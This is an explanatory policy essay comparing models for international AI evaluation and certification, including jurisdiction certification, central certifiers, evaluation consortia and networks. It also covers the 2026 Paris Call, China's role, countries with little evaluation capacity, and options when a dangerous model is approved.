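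Their roadmap for standards organisations and international bodies has five phases. These organisations would build an infrastructure for coherent rules, develop AI standards faster, and make certification and assurance the "unifying layer". They would then design standards, rules and technology compatible with national sovereignty. In the last phase, they would bring in more participants.

Accreditation bodies are obvious candidates to run such a layer, because some already accredit certifiers of AI management systems. They also pose little threat to sovereignty, since B could rely on an accredited auditor in A and keep its own limit of 0.90 for the CV software. But if wider participation is the last phase, it could hurt latecomers, who will inherit standards and certification schemes that others designed.

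The roadmap for governments takes 60 months. A government that began in January 2027 would start building its verification systems at the end of 2028 and finish connecting them with those of other countries at the end of 2031. This seems realistic for management-system certificates, given how slowly the accreditation network adds new subjects, but it is very slow for frontier models.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

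*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. The organization would examine whether a country oversees its AI industry to an agreed international standard.

Suppose the frontier model inside the CV software comes from country D. The organisation's inspectors would visit D's regulator and might ask whether it can legally demand tests, whether its staff understand them, and what it did the last time a developer failed one. The developer's secrets could stay with D's authorities. The organisation would also assess regulators on behalf of every country, whereas the FDA assessed 28 European inspectorates only for itself. Ten countries would need 90 assessments if they all assessed one another, but only ten if the organisation did it for them.

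Members would enforce the standards through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could make both measures a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with a jurisdiction that had lost its certificate could then lose its own.

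These rules would affect businesses well outside the AI industry. If a furniture factory in country C planned its production with D's model, A would have to refuse the furniture. The factory would probably look for another model, and D's developers would press their government to regain its certificate. But customs officers can't tell by inspecting the furniture which software the factory used, so A would depend on declarations from importers, who might not know either.

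The proposal borrows from existing organisations for aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering. The Financial Action Task Force evaluates countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of the countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided in May 2021 that Mexico's aviation authority no longer met international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the country's rating in September 2023. The restriction applied to every Mexican airline regardless of its own safety record, which is unfair but gives the whole industry a reason to want a better regulator.

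The FAA had this power because Mexican airlines need the American market. Few countries have similar power over the United States, whose own regulator had failed to understand the 737 MAX a few years earlier. An AI organisation would face the same imbalance. If it withdrew certification from a country that makes many of the leading models, the other members would have to give up those models and the goods that depend on them, so they would be strongly tempted to judge the country's oversight adequate.

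Trade law could also discourage members from using the ban. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) report in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that fear of conflict with WTO rules has kept trade measures out of environmental treaties. Trager and colleagues' design depends on such measures, so its members would need to decide early how to justify them. The design also covers only civilian AI, so a government could continue a dangerous project under its defence ministry.

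### A central certifier or a consortium of evaluators

With a central certifier, the CV company would apply only once and could not seek an easier certificate from a more lenient rival. But the certifier would have to choose between A's limit and B's, or act as a central laboratory that reports the ratio of 0.85 and lets each country decide whether that passes.

People who propose a central body for frontier AI often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes such an agency among four possible institutions. It assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on more computing power, and notes that frontier development needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. Inspectors could therefore find where developers train their largest models. They would still have to judge whether each model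 was safe, which is harder than checking a country's declared stock of uranium.

If every country relies on a single certifier, they also share its errors. Suppose the certifier has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous capability. Every country would then have the same 5% chance of missing it. If three countries test the model separately with that same error rate, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Real errors would not be fully independent, since evaluators share methods. Separate testing would also produce more false alarms. If each country has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, at least one of the three would do so about 14% of the time.

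*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a looser body than a certifier. The consortium would bring together developers and independent evaluators, decide which evaluations were most urgent and delegate them. It could also help manage developers' own policies on when to add safeguards, and coordinate the response when an evaluation revealed a danger.

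They want the consortium partly because developers, evaluators and regulators would otherwise have to deal with one another separately. In an invented example with five developers, six evaluators and ten regulators, there would be 140 relationships between the groups, compared with 21 if each organisation dealt only with the consortium. They also worry that evaluators duplicate work on some risks and neglect others. In September 2023, they knew of six independent organisations that evaluated such risks, and could name developer partners for only one, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR.

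Developers would have a practical reason to join the consortium, since they would know what to expect from evaluators. But they would then be members of the organisation that decides how to test their products. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want third parties to evaluate a model's capabilities as well as its wider effects. Those evaluators would need protection from the developers. The consortium could, for example, let developers comment on test methods but not choose their evaluator or vote on whether to publish a result.

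### Arguments for and against a centre

Cihon, Maas and Kemp treat centralisation as a matter of degree and look at how it has worked in other fields. One argument for it is that a powerful body can prevent contradictions. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, countries encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace older chemicals, even though hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. Resolving the conflict required an amendment many years later. Two AI bodies could also contradict each other if one told evaluators to keep complete logs of dangerous tests and the other told them to delete the logs.

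Centralisation can also save money. When forums are separate, governments and civil society groups have to send people to each one, and each forum has to hire its own machine learning experts, who are scarce. This is hardest on poor countries.

The main argument against a central body is how long it takes to create one. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38% among 125 parties. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expect AI negotiations to be especially slow because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more about the technology than most governments.

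A central body also gives lobbyists a single institution to win over, and if it is weak but survives, it may block a better one. Governments usually have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. According to Cihon, Maas and Kemp, for example, negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

They conclude that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but getting stuck with a bad one may be worse than fragmentation. Regular renegotiation and expiry dates would reduce that risk. In the meantime, they recommend watching whether the separate efforts become coordinated on their own.

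Events since 2020 support both sides of their argument. The network of evaluation institutes produced joint tests and guidance much faster than governments could have ratified a treaty. But this work required little of its members, since none has to accept another's results.

### Does a network really have no centre?

Supporters of networks prefer to describe them as having several centres rather than none. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues for distributed governance in which "multiple centers of effort" work in parallel. "Several centres" is the more accurate description, because some participants in any AI network will have far more power than others.

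Standards committees decide what auditors look for. Each country has one vote on a draft ISO standard, but large companies and large countries tend to have more influence over the text because the experts who write it need employers who can spare them for several years. A country can also shape assessments elsewhere without belonging to the network of evaluation institutes. Chinese experts, for instance, led the work on the data-quality standard for AI.

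Peer evaluators influence which accreditation bodies can join a mutual recognition arrangement, and the experienced evaluators come from established bodies. A new body must therefore satisfy people whose employers may later compete with it for clients. They may judge fairly, but because their reports are confidential, a rejected applicant will find it hard to convince outsiders if they don't.

Large certification firms have a different advantage. BSI, for example, is Britain's national standards body as well as a certifier. A small firm in A may follow the same standard just as carefully, but BSI's people are more likely to have discussed its wording in draft. A multinational client will also find it easier to hire one firm with offices in many countries.

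Developers and the few institutes they allow to test their models would probably hold the most power. If a developer gave only two of a hundred accredited laboratories access to its model, those two would in effect be at the centre of the system, even if every member had an equal vote.

Members of a network could limit this power by publishing who pays the experts on each committee, who employs the peer evaluators, and which institutes have had access to each model and on what terms. They could also reserve some evaluation work for newer institutes, supervised by an experienced one. A dissatisfied country would still find it harder to know where to complain than it would with a central certifier, because each committee in a network can blame another.

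### What the Paris call promises

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting with government leaders, AI executives and researchers that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories commit to "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Common technical standards, tools and methods would support this framework. The signatories also recognise that the network of evaluation institutes can help make methods and results more comparable.

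They agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test protocols and results. This would help the institute in B check A's scores.

The promises on access are weaker. Developers will support evaluations by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices and arrangements. A developer that admits only evaluators it likes could probably continue to do so. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". B may therefore recognise A's standards but doesn't have to. The text does not mention accreditation or mutual recognition, and it creates no body that could examine a country's regulator.

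Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's version, lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, as does the Dutch version, but the Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), omits the word. The omission is small, but recognition between countries depends on someone verifying the assessors' work.

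Even the list of governments that signed the declaration is uncertain. The Canadian version names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the Dutch version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Those three governments took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). They may have signed a little later, since the declaration was open to new endorsements, or the Dutch list may include every government that attended.

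The companies that signed Macron's Paris Call include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. It adds that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the call's content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

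His criticism applies more to some parts than others. A developer can ignore a promise to shut down a dangerous model if no regulator enforces it. The repository could be useful even without sanctions if enough institutes contribute. But an institute might withhold results that embarrass its own country's developers, and nothing in the declaration would let the others find out.

### China inside one network and outside another

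China belongs to the accreditation network and takes part in comparisons between metrology institutes, but it is not in the network of government AI evaluators. Whether China is a member would therefore depend partly on the system's design. A recognition system for management certificates would include China from the start, unlike one that grew out of the evaluation institutes.

Chinese researchers want some of the same things as the Paris signatories. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report whose writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions, calls for countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Its contributors include Henry Papadatos of SaferAI and Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, who are also among the Paris call's civil-society signatories on the Canadian list.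 The report shows that experts on both sides can agree on a goal, but it does not represent any government's position, and getting their governments to exchange test results is harder.

Western and Chinese institutes would have good reason not to share transcripts of their hacking tests with each other. They could still compare measurements on harmless tasks, using open-weight models, to see whether their methods agree before either side had to reveal anything sensitive. Governments could discuss such a comparison at the G20, which includes both China and the United States. Britain plans to give AI a prominent place in its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

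Leaving China out would make the network easier to run but less useful. If a Chinese company built the model inside the CV software, B might have no evaluation from the developer's home country that it could check or trust. B could download and test an open-weight model itself, but for a closed one it would depend on the company.

### Countries without assessors or laboratories

The World Internet Conference report also assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks, using 22 indicators and public information up to August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements on some indicators, such as reporting incidents and near misses. The sample was not meant to represent the world, and countries outside it may well have even less capacity.

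Suppose, again with invented numbers, that country C has three AI auditors and no accreditation body. If an accreditation programme for AI costs $500,000 a year, C would spend about $167,000 per auditor, while a country with 100 auditors would spend $5,000. C would also have to pay for translations and peer evaluators' visits, and its auditors would have to wait years for international recognition, by which time few of them would still be in business.

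C has cheaper options. Its auditors could apply to an accreditation body abroad, or C could share one with its neighbours, as a group of southern African countries does through the accreditation service SADCAS. It could also accept foreign certificates without issuing any, as the countries that recently joined the Common Criteria arrangement do. With this last option, C would get assessed products quickly, but its companies would pay foreign auditors, and few people in C would learn how to judge an assessment. If nobody abroad tests models in C's languages, its residents would also rely on results that may not hold for them.

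A shared repository would help C more than A, which can run its own tests. But C would need a few people who can read the results and notice what is missing. Richer members could train them by letting them join evaluations, much as members have done in the joint tests. Paying for their travel would also help, because a country that can't afford to attend meetings gets little use from its vote.

C also has little bargaining power. A developer may give an institute in a large market access to an unreleased model because it wants to sell there, but losing C's customers would hardly matter to the developer. Several small countries could ask for access together and appoint one team to test for all of them.

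Even countries as large as France and Germany agreed in July 2026 to have their evaluation bodies cooperate more closely, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026). They want a European capacity for evaluation before leaving the job to private laboratories or foreign authorities, though their declaration named no projects or funding. If France and Germany are reluctant to depend on foreign evaluators, C has at least as much reason to be, but it can't afford to build its own capacity.

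Certifying countries could leave C, which has no AI developers, worse off if the international body expected every member to have a full AI regulator. C might then lose its certificate, and some of its exports, for lacking a regulator it doesn't yet need. The body could avoid this by asking countries without developers to follow only the trade rules, and by helping them build a regulator once they need one.

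### When a regime fails or a model is dangerous

Suppose D's regulator approves a model even though tests showed it could attack power networks. If D's accredited assessors did poor work, the accreditation network could suspend the accreditation body that supervised them. B could also stop accepting reports from D. Neither step would change the model or stop its developer from training it further, using it internally or selling it wherever buyers don't ask for a certificate. If the developer has published the weights, even D's government can't recall all the copies.

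Withdrawing recognition could also leave the others with less information, because D's institute might no longer have a reason to share its test results. B would then know less about the model it was most worried about. A partial suspension would be better. The others would stop accepting D's verdicts but keep exchanging evidence and warnings with its institute.

Members of the organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues could do more, because they could ban products and withhold chips. Withholding chips would mostly affect D's next models, since the chips already in its data centres would continue to work. It would also become less effective if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power. A central certifier could refuse to approve the model but could not enter D's data centres without D's consent. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002 and announced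 a few weeks later that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Only the developer or a government with authority over it can normally stop a training run. Under the Paris call, developers commit to building mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The call does not specify who outside the company could order a shutdown, or on what evidence.

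A supporter of a central body would answer that this weakness comes from how little power governments have been willing to share. If the few countries that host frontier developers authorised one body to halt a training run, it could act within hours, while members of a network were still deciding which test to trust. The body could also act when a government wanted to protect its own developer.

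A supporter of the network could reply that those countries can already pass laws to halt a run at home. If they won't do that, they are even less likely to let foreigners do it. Having several independent regulators also means that others can act when the one closest to the company hesitates, as aviation regulators abroad did when they grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. The CV company could also have its audit accepted abroad without waiting for the United States and China to sign a treaty.

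Supporters of certifying countries would say that both are wrong to treat governments' preferences as fixed, because the threat of losing trade could persuade a government to regulate its developers. This is their best argument, but it depends on which countries join. A group that needs American models and Chinese goods can't credibly threaten to do without either.
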